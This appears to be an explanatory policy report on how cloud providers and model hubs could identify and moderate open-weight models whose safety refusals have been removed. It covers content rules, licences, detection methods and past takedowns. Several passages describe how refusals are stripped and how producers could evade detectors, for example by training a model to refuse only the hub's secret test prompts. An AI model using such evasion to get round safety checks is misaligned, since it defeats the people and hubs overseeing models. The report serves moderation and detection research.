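### Proposals to verify cloud customers

Governments could require all cloud providers to check who their customers are, so that users could no longer stay anonymous by switching providers. Banks already have such "know your customer" duties. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a version for companies that sell AI compute. They wanted it to apply only above a threshold set to cover the most advanced models and exempt ordinary developers.

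The main American proposal is a rule the Commerce Department put forward in January 2024. It would make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump ordered the department to write rules requiring the identity checks in January 2021, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added the reporting duty.

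The reporting duty would not cover a small fine-tune. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while training an adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model through a full 12-hour session on a T4 takes about 10¹⁸, or 100 million times less. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers and would have set a lower threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning. That threshold was still about 30 million times what the T4 session uses, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

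The identity checks, by contrast, had no minimum amount of compute. Trump's 2021 order covered "complimentary" and trial services on which customers can run software they choose, a description that plausibly fits a free notebook. Foreign users of Colab might then have had to give Google much more than an email address, and Google would have needed a way to tell which users were foreign.

The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final rule. On his first day back, Trump revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the AI reporting duty. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the Commerce Department could still finalize the identity-check requirement without the reporting duty.

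Even under a strict identity rule, an operator would know who was using a GPU but not what they were making. The rule could help investigators trace the maker of a model already used in a crime, provided the maker had used a cloud service and investigators could link the model to that service. It would not affect people working on home computers. The burden would fall heavily on foreign students without the right documents, who are among the people free notebooks are supposed to help.

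## What model hubs forbid, and the measures they can take

A notebook operator deals with a model while someone is still making it. A hub has more to base a rule on because it receives the finished files, usually with a page on which the maker explains what the model is for. Most hub rules concern that stated purpose or the material a model produces, and hardly any concern what the maker did to the model.

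### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face's current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no changes to it as of its last capture on 21 October 2026. So Hugging Face had apparently not rewritten its rules in the first seven weeks after Nvidia announced the purchase.

Two of the bans deal with computer crime. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, users may not post content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", or content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The list also bans cryptocurrency mining, rewarding people for likes and filling repositories with irrelevant data, three practices that mainly harm the host.

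Hugging Face also bans sexual content used for harassment or created "without explicit consent", and any sexual content involving minors, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. It restricts hate speech, terrorist content, other people's private information and intellectual property infringement as well.

Hugging Face called consent a core value in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) and applied it both to what users see on the site and to how people's identities are represented. Consent also comes up in a clause that allows the company to moderate other types of content as machine learning advances. The clause, which appears in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*, does not specify those types.

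Hugging Face hardly needs that clause to remove content. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) already allowed it to take down anything "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern, so it has had the authority to delete every safety-stripped model on the site. But it has no rule establishing in advance whether producers may upload such a model, or obliging it to act on complaints.

Hugging Face's policy also requires users, before uploading, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This goes further than the policy's bans, which mostly depend on what the content is or what its maker intended, because it makes uploaders consider what others could do with the content. The duty comes from Australian regulation, but it is unclear whether it applies only to Australian users, because ConductAtlas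 describes it that way in one place and as a duty on all users in another.

### How other services compare

The table covers four other services that people use to share models or the code that modifies them. Ollama, the program for running models locally, also has a public library that users can upload to.

| Service | Examples of what it bans | Sexual images of real people | Removing a model's safeguards |
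|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | content designed for unauthorised access; sexual content involving minors | banned without explicit consent | not mentioned |
| Civitai | models that generate child sexual abuse material; incest and self-harm content | banned, along with every other depiction of a real person | not mentioned in its 2025 announcements |
| GitHub | projects designed for, or suggesting, the creation of child abuse material or terrorist propaganda | banned if a project encourages making them without consent | not mentioned |
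| Ollama | "harmful, offensive, or illegal content" | covered only by that general ban | not mentioned |
| ModelScope (Alibaba's general AI policy) | sexually explicit content; disinformation; promotion of weapons | non-consensual nudity banned | users should avoid attempts to "bypass AI safeguards" |

Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) are the least specific. They require users to act lawfully and forbid transmitting harmful content, but have no rules specific to models. An uploader would have to guess whether a model that will produce offensive text counts as offensive content. Ollama can end anyone's access for any reason with notice, so in practice its policy depends almost entirely on what its staff decide.

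Alibaba comes closest to banning the removal of safeguards. Its *Usage Policy* covers the company's "platforms, APIs, and open-source models" and prohibits users from bypassing AI safeguards. Read literally, this could include training a model to stop refusing requests. But the rule appears under "Platform Abuse", next to a ban on opening several accounts to evade restrictions, and its examples are reverse engineering, malicious prompts and scraping, which are mostly things people do to a running service. The policy also does not name ModelScope, so it is weak evidence that the hub forbids safety-stripped models.

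None of these services clearly bans removing safeguards in itself. Such a ban would apply regardless of the producer's intent or how dangerous the resulting model was.

### "Designed for" and "capable of"

Rules about what a model is "designed for" concern what Gorwa and Veale call intended use, while rules about what it is "capable of" concern potential use.

GitHub deliberately chose a "designed for" rule. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), it asked for comments on a ban on projects that are "designed for" making NCII or disinformation, or that encourage or suggest such uses. It wanted to restrict these tools without stopping valuable research. GitHub has since extended the wording to large language models. The current rule covers sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda and NCII, but not disinformation.

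GitHub decides whether a project breaks the rule by looking at its configuration, marketing and documentation, the sites it links to, and the kind of support its maintainers offer. This test could catch DeepFaceLab's link to a deepfake pornography site, which a moderator could find in a minute without running the software.

A rule based on capability would catch far more models. Any good writing model can produce propaganda, and any good coding model can help with malicious code, since much of it resembles ordinary code for copying files, encrypting data or contacting a server. A hub that removed every model capable of these things would have to remove the base models that most of its users come for.

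A "designed for" rule relies mostly on evidence supplied by the model's maker, who can describe an abusive model as a research tool or leave the model card blank. GitHub reduces this problem by also looking at links and user support, but these help little when an account only uploads files.

Civitai found a workable way to ban one kind of model based on what it can do. Its *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove any model or image based on a real person, including harmless ones and fan art of a film character in which the actor is recognisable. Moderators no longer have to ask whether the uploader meant the model for pornography. The rule works because a likeness adapter has one narrow ability, reproducing a person's appearance, and its name and sample images usually reveal this. A chatbot stripped of its safeguards does everything the original did and refuses less often,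 so a hub has no equally narrow ability to ban.

### Three models under the same rules

Suppose a producer removes the refusals from an eight-billion-parameter chatbot and uploads it to Hugging Face. In the model card, the producer writes only that the model answers every question.

The ban on content designed for unauthorised access does not apply, because the producer has built nothing for that purpose. The ban on content that "attempts to" generate malicious code is harder to apply. If it covers any model that will write malware on request, it also covers many models whose makers left the safeguards in, since users often get around those safeguards. A narrower reading, covering only models made to write malware, would exclude this one.

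The duty to minimise risk provides the best textual argument for removal, because the chatbot could write pro-terror material and its producer has removed one of the main obstacles to this. But Hugging Face does not define "appropriate steps", and the producer might argue that a warning or an access form was enough. GitHub would have even weaker grounds for removal, because a promise to answer everything does not specifically suggest terrorism or child abuse. On the wording alone, the chatbot would probably stay up on both sites.

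If a second account uploads the same files with a model card that advertises them for breaking into company networks, Hugging Face has a strong case for removal, because the account has announced an unlawful purpose. A moderator is unlikely to be persuaded by the objection that the weights themselves were never "designed" for hacking.

GitHub's AI rule does not mention cyberattacks, and its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy explicitly allows dual-use security material, which serves both defenders and attackers. GitHub does ban direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, and its *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid content that promotes unlawful activities, which would include an advertisement for break-ins. If the card instead offered the model for penetration testing, where a company pays someone to attack its own systems, neither site would have an obvious reason to object.

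The second account could therefore comply by rewriting a few sentences, and the model would be just as useful to a criminal. Restricting the advertisement still has some value because it makes the model harder to find for people who are looking for an attack tool and do not know which ordinary-looking model would work.

The third model is an adapter that makes an image generator reproduce a real woman's face. The uploader did not have her permission, but the sample pictures show her fully dressed. Civitai would remove the adapter under the 2025 rule. On GitHub, it would break the AI rule if its page or links suggested making sexual pictures of her.

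Hugging Face's ban on non-consensual sexual content does not clearly apply to the adapter, because it contains no sexual pictures and will produce one only if a user asks. 404 Media reported that users moved thousands of such models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. Hugging Face might also be able to act on privacy grounds, though its policy's example of a privacy violation is publishing someone's address.

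The clause on evolving challenges fits better. Hugging Face ties it to consent, and said in 2023 that consent extended to how people's identities are represented. Hugging Face could remove the adapter on that basis without stretching its principles. The argument is much weaker for the chatbot because it doesn't represent anyone's identity.

### Measures short of deletion

Hugging Face has options between leaving a model alone and deleting it. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* lists measures ranging from asking the uploader to change something to closing the account. The list is open-ended, so the company can also take other measures.

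The process usually starts with a report. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This gives a producer a chance to fix an honest mistake, such as a missing warning. It works poorly for a woman who has found an adapter that generates her face, because the uploader and everyone else can read her complaint. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead.

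The mildest measure is the "Not For All Audiences" label. According to Hugging Face's 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, a visitor sees a pop-up and clicks "View Content" to continue. Users can turn the pop-up off permanently in their settings. The label helps people avoid violent or sexual material they don't want to see, but it doesn't stop anyone who is looking for the model. A program that downloads the files directly would not show the warning.

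Unranking makes a model harder to discover by reducing its visibility in the trending list and in users' feeds, as Hugging Face described in the newsletter. People who already know the model's name can still get it, so the measure should work best against producers who want a large audience. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai also made models of real people harder to find, and stopped their makers earning money from them, before it banned them.

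Gating makes users accept conditions or ask permission before they can download a model, but it is usually much less strict than it sounds. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the user has to log in and share a username and email address with the model's author. By default, the system then approves the request automatically. An author can approve requests by hand instead, and can also ask users for their country or a reason for the request, and reject individual users later.

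Gating gives a company real control over the release of an early research model, and Meta used a version of it to screen people who wanted Llama 2. It makes less sense as a safeguard against a producer of safety-stripped models, because the producer decides who gets access. Hugging Face's 2023 list included "requesting" that an author turn gating on. A cooperative author might then admit only researchers, but an uncooperative one could leave approval automatic, which would keep out only people who have no account or won't share an email address.

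Gating ends anonymous downloads through other programs, because users must request access in a browser and then identify themselves to the software. It also gives the model's author a list of everyone who asked for access. That list could help investigators, but it would also give an abusive author the contact details of people who came to examine the model.

Hugging Face may also ask an author to make a repository private. The files stay on the site, but only the owner and members of the owner's organisation can open them. If the author refuses, the company can disable access. This stops all new downloads from that repository, including those by safety researchers.

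Some services can restrict running a model on their sites and still let people download it. Civitai did this in July 2025, when it blocked 563 adapters, merges and other derivatives from its online image generator (Civitai, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). The block stopped only people who had no suitable GPU and did not want to set one up elsewhere.

In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub restricts access to dual-use material to interrupt an attack that is using the site to deliver files. It usually starts by putting the material behind a login, aims to lift the restriction after the attack, and treats full removal as a last resort. This approach works better against attacks in which thousands of infected machines fetch a file automatically than against the spread of safety-stripped models, which a person needs to download only once.

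Suspending an account is the most severe measure. An established producer could lose dozens of models and a following built up over years, but someone who has just opened an account to upload one file loses almost nothing. Suspension can also take down a producer's harmless models along with the one that broke the rules. Users can contest a decision by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, but ConductAtlas found no stated notice period and no deadline for the company to respond.

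### What base-model licences add

A derivative is subject to the base model's licence as well as the hub's policy. The company that released the base model holds whatever rights exist in it, and the licence sets conditions on copying and changing the weights. Some licences also restrict how every derivative may be used.

Hugging Face has promoted one family of licences, the Open Responsible AI Licences, or OpenRAIL. The OpenRAIL licence for the early Stable Diffusion models lets people modify and share the models freely, but anyone who distributes a derivative must include the same list of forbidden uses. An adapter three generations removed from the original should therefore still carry the list.

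Meta's licence for Llama works in a similar way. The *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model for illegal activity or letting others do so. It also prohibits intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. That second prohibition is much closer to a direct ban on safety-stripped models than anything in Hugging Face's rules. A stripped Llama 3.2 can therefore break Meta's terms even if the hub hosting it has no specific rule against it.

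The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences contain no restrictions on use. MIT requires people to keep the copyright notice, and Apache also requires them to mark the files they changed. Someone can remove all of a model's refusals, sell the result and still comply with either licence. DeepSeek released its R1 model under MIT. Alibaba has published many Qwen models under Apache, so it is doubtful that its general usage policy binds a person who only downloads the weights.

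As a result, whether a licence forbids removing a model's safeguards has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Removing them from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which fits on a phone, breaks its licence, but removing them from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, does not. DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Llama and others on Qwen, so two models from the same account, with nearly the same name, can come with different obligations.

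Longpre and colleagues found that models offering only open weights overtook fully open-source ones for the first time in 2025. That shift partly reflects secrecy about training data, so it does not show that licences now restrict users more.

Use restrictions can change behaviour when a hub decides to follow them. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 July 2025, newly prohibited sexually explicit content, even for people running the weights on their own machines. Civitai responded by blocking the 563 derivatives from its generator and removing fewer than 6,000 explicit images made with the affected models.

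But Civitai said those derivatives had seen very little use. The change did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Stable Diffusion XL, on which much of the site's activity depends, because both came out under OpenRAIL licences that Stability AI could not change later. A developer can tighten the terms for later releases, but people will keep building on an older model if it is good enough and its licence is looser.

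Enforcing a model's licence is mostly up to the licensor. Meta asks people to report violations to its own address. Someone harmed by a derivative normally cannot sue over a licence they are not party to. If Meta wanted Hugging Face to remove a Llama model stripped of its safeguards, it could send a copyright notice. The uploader could file a counter-notice, and Meta would then have 14 business days to take legal action.

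Such a case could be risky for the developer. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training program produces them automatically. If copyright does not apply, the developer would have to rely on contract law, which is harder to enforce against someone who got the files from a redistributor and never agreed to the developer's terms. Suing a hobbyist would also cost far more than the hobbyist could pay, and a loss could weaken the developer's claim to everything else it has released.

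Hugging Face could act without waiting for the developer, because its own policy prohibits content that infringes others' intellectual property. A moderator would first have to establish that a model descends from Llama 3.2 and that someone deliberately removed its safeguards.

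## How a hub can recognise a safety-stripped model

A moderator can't apply a rule or a licence to a safety-stripped model until someone finds it. Hugging Face hosts far too many models for staff to read every model card, so most of the search has to be automatic. The signals range from a word in the model's name, which takes almost no computing to check, to the model's answers to test prompts, which take GPU time to generate.

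### Why malware scans do not help

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site already scans every file for malware each time the owner changes the repository. If the scanner flags a file, visitors see a warning and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it. Cisco provides this scanning with an updated version of the antivirus program ClamAV. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-checking service, added its results to the site's file pages in October 2025. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 security paper, describes Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in scanners.

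The scanners exist because some model files can contain code as well as weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that pickle, the default format for PyTorch models, can run code as soon as someone loads the file. That code could steal a user's passwords before they run the model. Hugging Face therefore lists the functions that a pickle file would import. It also uses a scanner from the security company JFrog to examine any code inside model files. Such code is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

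A safety-stripped model's file contains the same kind of numbers as the original's, usually in tables of the same size, with only some of the values changed. The model does not need hidden code, and a malware scanner will correctly pass the file because loading it does not harm the computer. To learn whether the model refuses requests, the hub has to read what the uploader has written about it, compare its weights with another model's, or run it.

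### Names, tags and model cards

Producers who want an audience usually advertise in the model's name or tags that they have removed its safeguards. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for 18 terms associated with such models. As of 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, excluding image generators and other models that do not produce text. These repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for a single mainstream model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

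This count could include harmless models and miss safety-stripped ones. The search terms included "role-play" and "freed", which the maker of a harmless storytelling model might also use. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a similar search, in which a classifier rejected 30.3% of the results as false positives. A keyword search also misses any model with an ordinary name and a blank model card.

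The uploader's identity is another signal that is easy to check. The top 20 accounts in Sokhansanj's data hosted 54% of the repositories and received 85.8% of the tracked downloads, so Hugging Face could cover most downloads of openly labelled models by watching a few accounts. Some of those accounts also repackage ordinary models, so their new uploads still need a closer look.

### Inferring a model's status from its relatives

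A model card may omit the word "uncensored" but still name the model's parent or its training data. If the parent never refuses requests, or the data pairs harmful questions with helpful answers, the new model probably answers harmful questions too. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on this idea.

The study began with 17,104 language models from Hugging Face. Most came from searches for 15 terms such as "uncensored", and the rest came from a directory of models, a survey of AI applications and searches for well-known model names. The study added 1,309 datasets associated with these models, then represented the models and datasets as points in a graph, with arrows from each one to anything made from it by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or copying.

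A language model converted each point's description and listed parents into a list of 4,096 numbers. Lin and colleagues then trained a graph attention network, which updates each point's numbers using those of its neighbours:

h′ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is the list for a neighbour u, W is a matrix that the network learns, and αᵥᵤ is the weight it gives to that neighbour. So a model with an almost empty card can get most of its description from its parent and its training data. A final step converts the result into a probability that the model is uncensored.

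The researchers labelled 1,218 uncensored and 1,218 censored models, along with 171 datasets, for training and testing. They compared the network with simpler methods on the labelled models.

| Method | Accuracy on language models |
|---|---|
| Searching the metadata for keywords | 74.2% |
| Asking Llama 3.3 70B to judge the metadata | 85.4% |
| Spreading known labels along the graph's links | 87.0% |
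| Graph attention network | 98.9% |

The network would probably do worse on a whole hub. Its uncensored examples were models that a directory or their own makers had described as uncensored, and its censored examples came from companies and other established organisations whose documentation mentioned safety training. Most uploads to a hub fit neither group, which makes them harder to classify. For instance, the card for a hobbyist's medical fine-tune that doesn't mention safety resembles an uncensored model's card in some ways and an official model's card in others.

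Some errors also came from the wording of the cards. The network flagged Meta's safety-trained Llama 3.2 1B because its card warned about unpredictable output. It missed a model that had "uncensored" in its name but no description or recorded relatives.

The network classified 11,598 models in the full graph as uncensored. The graph contained only 17,104 of the more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, so this count is weak evidence of how common uncensored models are on the site as a whole, although Lin and colleagues present it as a discovery among all 700,000. To check the classifications, the researchers put 55 harmful prompts to 84 of the flagged models. On average, these models answered 69.3% of the prompts without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23.1% for 22 censored models.

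The total also includes models that nobody stripped, because Lin and colleagues count any model without adequate safeguards. They count base models such as GPT-J, whose developers never taught them to refuse. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official base model with almost 20 million downloads. About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of other models, nearly all of them quantized.

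Only 1,916 of the models (16.52%) had the "Not For All Audiences" label. Lin and colleagues treat the label as a sign that Hugging Face had identified a model as violating its policy. But uploaders can add the label themselves, so Hugging Face may have identified fewer than 1,916 violating models.

A hub could run this kind of detector with little hardware, since the researchers needed only one server with one GPU. Its main weakness is that it depends on what uploaders disclose. Hugging Face's field for naming a base model is optional, and the site does not verify it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models have no documented parent.

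### Finding the parent from the file

The simplest way to identify a file without trusting its uploader is by its hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a hub could keep a list of hashes for models it has removed and block exact re-uploads with very little computation. But changing a single weight changes the hash. So do quantization and format conversion, as Messenger (2026) points out in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*. Redistributors routinely do both, so a hash list would miss most repackaged copies.

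Comparing the models' weights works much better. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that a model still closely resembles its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples the same positions in each model's matrices and measures how closely the samples match. A score near 1 means the samples are nearly proportional, while a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 when compared with the original and 0.003 when compared with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool takes about two minutes per model and needs no GPU, because it downloads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model. At that speed, checking 3 million models would take about 100,000 hours on one ordinary computer, or about six weeks on 100 computers.

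modelDNA can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged. When a merged model is a weighted average of its parents, a sample from it is the same weighted average of the parents' samples, so the tool can solve for the proportions. For one merge whose producer had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. A hub could use this to find stripped models among a merge's ingredients, but only if they were already on its list of candidates.

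modelDNA identified the correct parent from eight candidates for each of 13 models, and it made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) also separated descendants from independently trained models without error in tests that included GPT-2, even after fine-tuning, pruning or quantization. In a smaller check on public models, their method correctly identified three relatives of Llama 2 and seven unrelated models. These results are promising, but the samples are tiny compared with the number of models on a hub.

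Neither method can link a model to one whose answers it learned to imitate, because the two share no weights. People can also disguise a model's weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim their tool would withstand a determined effort to do so.

The bigger limitation for a moderator is that a model's lineage reveals little about what somebody changed. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B with the official version trained to follow instructions. Four methods gave the pair similarity scores of at least 0.998, even though the models behave very differently. At 4 bits, modelDNA cannot reliably tell a quantized original from a lightly fine-tuned model. Lineage could therefore show that a model came from Llama 3.2 and that Meta's licence applies, but not that anyone had removed its refusals.

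### Comparing the weights with the original

Once a hub knows a model's parent, it can subtract the parent's weights from the model's and study the difference. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used such differences to discover behaviours that fine-tuning had added, without seeing the training data.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, applied the idea to refusals and combined it with a measurement of the model at work:

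- **The change in the weights.** Common methods of removing refusals alter a matrix in a simple, repetitive way, whereas other training tends to produce a more complicated difference. Hurtado measures this as E₁ = σ₁² / Σσᵢ², where each σ is the strength of one pattern in the difference and σ₁ is the strongest. A value near 1 means that a single pattern accounts for almost the whole change.
- **The change in the model's internal state.** A safety-trained model processes a harmful request differently from a similar harmless one. Hurtado measures that gap in the uploaded model and divides it by the gap in the original. The ratio is near 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 if somebody has removed it.

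Each measurement makes up for a weakness in the other. The weight measurement also reacts to training that strengthens refusals, because such training can produce an equally simple change. The internal measurement can miss models whose makers removed refusals in a more complicated way.

Hurtado tested the combination on 57 safety-stripped models and 37 with harmless changes. The combination would score a random stripped model higher than a random harmless one about 95% of the time. It caught 90% of the stripped models and wrongly flagged 11% of the others in model families that Hurtado had not used to set the threshold. Merged models accounted for a disproportionate share of the false flags.

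The method fails if the uploader tells the hub which model is the original and lies. A stripped model seems to have changed very little when it is compared with an original that is also safety-stripped. A hub could avoid this by identifying the original for itself and using the copy in the developer's own account. Hurtado recommends a stricter safeguard, such as a hash signed by the developer. Even when the hub uses the correct original, someone with full control of a model can train it to pass. Hurtado did this with one small model, which remained unsafe and lost little of its general ability.

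Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, tried to detect stripped models without comparing them with the original. His scanner gives a model 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and measures how far apart its internal states are for the two kinds of prompt, in standard deviations. It takes 10 to 40 seconds on an A100, but it classified only 10 of 14 models correctly. Two stripped models passed with scores well above the threshold of 3.5 and then complied with nearly every harmful request. Messenger could detect one of them, an altered version of Google's Gemma 2, by comparing it with the original, but the other passed that comparison too. When Hurtado tried the basic scanner on a larger set, it caught only 35% of the stripped models.

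### Running the model on test prompts

The most direct test is to ask the model for things it should refuse. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The prompts covered fraud, disinformation, breaches of European and Chinese rules, and other subjects, and nearly all were plain requests that made no attempt to trick the model. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. These figures replace the 74.1% and 18.8% in Sokhansanj's preprint, which other researchers have cited.

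The difference is large enough to show that many of these models have weaker safeguards. But Sokhansanj chose the 20 models to cover different families, with a preference for large and recent ones, so the average may not hold for the other 8,588 repositories. Model size had little effect. One model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones.

A hub running such tests at scale would need another model to judge the answers. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand according to whether they complied with the request, then compared five judge models against those labels. GPT-5 matched the labels in 99.7% of cases, but Llama 3.3 70B matched them in only 68.3%. A cheap judge could easily introduce more errors than the rest of the process.

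It is also hard to say how many harmful answers should count as a failure, because official models vary so much in how many they give. Messenger gave 20 harmful prompts to each of his 14 models.

| Model | Share of harmful prompts it complied with |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, official | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, official | 57% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, official | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base model without safety training | 88% |
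| Five safety-stripped models | 82% to 100% |

The official Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models in the table are versions trained to follow instructions. A compliance threshold of 80% would catch all five stripped models, but it would also flag Mistral's official model and Meta's base model. Raising the threshold enough to clear Mistral's model would miss one of the stripped models, which complied less often.

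Comparing each model with its own parent is fairer. Compliance rose from 5% to 100% in the altered Gemma model and from 57% to 93% in an altered Llama 3.1. A large increase does not show intent, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Producers could also train a model to refuse the hub's test prompts and answer everything else, so the hub would have to keep its prompts secret and change them regularly.

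### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if safety-stripped models are rare. Suppose a hub has 3 million models, of which 12,000 are safety-stripped, and a detector catches 95% of the stripped models but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 0.95 × 12,000 = 11,400 models and wrongly flags 0.01 × 2,988,000 = 29,880, so only about 28% of its flags are correct.

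The table adds two examples using Hurtado's figures of 90% caught and 11% wrongly flagged. In the last row, the hub tests only 10,000 models that a keyword search has picked out, 7,000 of which are really stripped.

| Detector | Models tested | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% caught, 1% wrongly flagged | 3,000,000 | 11,400 | 29,880 | 28% |
| 90% caught, 11% wrongly flagged | 3,000,000 | 10,800 | 328,680 | 3% |
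| 90% caught, 11% wrongly flagged | 10,000 keyword results | 6,300 | 330 | 95% |

The same detector goes from almost useless to quite reliable when a quick keyword search first narrows down the models it has to check. However, the hub would then miss every stripped model that the search missed, and those are the models whose producers have tried hardest to avoid attention.

A share of 28% is far too low for automatic deletion but might be acceptable if people reviewed every flag. At ten minutes per flag, the 41,280 flags in the first row would take one full-time reviewer 6,880 hours, or nearly four years, and the 339,480 in the second row would take more than 30 years.

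For nine out of ten flags across the whole hub to be right, a detector that catches 95% of stripped models must wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary model in 2,400. Hurtado's 37 harmlessly edited models are too few to establish such a low rate. A hub would first need to test many thousands of ordinary uploads, including merges and hobbyist fine-tunes, which are the easiest to mistake for stripped models.

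### What it would cost to test every upload

Lin and colleagues considered it infeasible to test models on a large scale, partly because each takes at least ten minutes to install. Sokhansanj lacked the computing power to test all 8,608 repositories. These objections apply less to a company that owns a hub, because it has much more money and already stores the files.

Adding Lin and colleagues' ten minutes for installation to the two to three minutes that Messenger's 20 prompts took on an A100 gives a rough estimate of 13 minutes per model. Testing 3 million models would then take 650,000 GPU-hours and cost about $710,000 at the $1.09 an hour that Thunder Compute advertised for an A100. Using 200 prompts instead of 20 would raise the total to about 2 million GPU-hours, or $2.2 million, which Nvidia, Hugging Face's prospective owner, could easily afford.

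Checking only new models would be cheaper still. Hugging Face grew from just over 2 million models in September 2025 to 2.9 million in July 2026, adding roughly 90,000 a month. At 13 minutes each, checking them would take 19,500 GPU-hours a month, or about 27 GPUs running constantly, and cost about $21,000.

The actual cost could be several times higher. Messenger's models had at most nine billion parameters, whereas GLM-5.3 at 16 bits would need at least 19 A100s just to hold its weights. Some repositories contain several quantized versions, and an adapter has to run on top of its base model. The hub would also have to repeat the test whenever the weights changed, as it does with malware scans. Otherwise, a producer could replace a harmless model after it passed. But many of the 3 million models do not generate text and would not need this test.

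On Longpre and colleagues' figures, Hugging Face could test a model only after its 200th download and still cover nearly all downloads with less than half the work. But people would have downloaded a stripped model 200 times before the hub tested it, and any of them could upload it again.

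## What hubs have removed and what they have left up

The best-known removals of models from hubs usually followed a complaint from a researcher, a journalist or another user about a particular upload. They did not start with an automatic scan. Nearly all the documented cases concern Hugging Face. The company has often not answered questions about its decisions, so much of the record comes from reporters and academics.

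### GPT-4chan, 2022

An early dispute was over GPT-4chan, a language model that Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from 4chan. He used it to run a chatbot that posted more than 30,000 messages on the forum before he shut it off. Anyone could download the model from Hugging Face or try it there in a browser.

Machine learning researchers objected, some on the model's Hugging Face discussion page. One graduate student tried the demo four times, using harmless tweets as the starting text. One result was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Other critics thought it was unethical to expose 4chan's users to the chatbot at all.

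Three days after the model went online, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but did not remove the model. He said it could stay if Kilcher added warnings about its limitations and turned off the browser demo and one-click deployment. This would have kept the model available to researchers while making it harder for casual users to run. Staff eventually blocked access completely, as Gorwa and Veale recount.

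Delangue had no specific rule to cite. Hugging Face had launched its hub without public terms of service. Its first terms, from May 2021, had little on moderation beyond a general right to remove content.

The company then wrote a content policy, but it took a year to set criteria for models. The August 2022 version had guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets the company only asked for public feedback. In June 2023 Hugging Face replaced this with a single list of restricted content. It also said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. The list included content promoting hate speech, which staff could have cited if they had faced another model like GPT-4chan.

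### The voices of Xi and Biden, 2023

By August 2023 the list also covered content published without the consent of the people it represents and content that violates an applicable licence. Hugging Face removed several models that generated singing in the voice of China's president, Xi Jinping. Gorwa and Veale drew attention to two of them, one of which included "Winnie the Pooh", a common joke about Xi, in its name.

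A Hugging Face co-founder personally took down one of the Xi models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* (2023). The co-founder explained that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software underlying the model, and that Hugging Face's own terms did not allow impersonation without consent.

But 404 Media found that Hugging Face was still hosting models that did essentially the same thing with President Joe Biden's voice. The licence argument might not apply to those models if their makers had used different software. The consent argument should apply equally to both presidents, unless Biden had agreed to the use of his voice.

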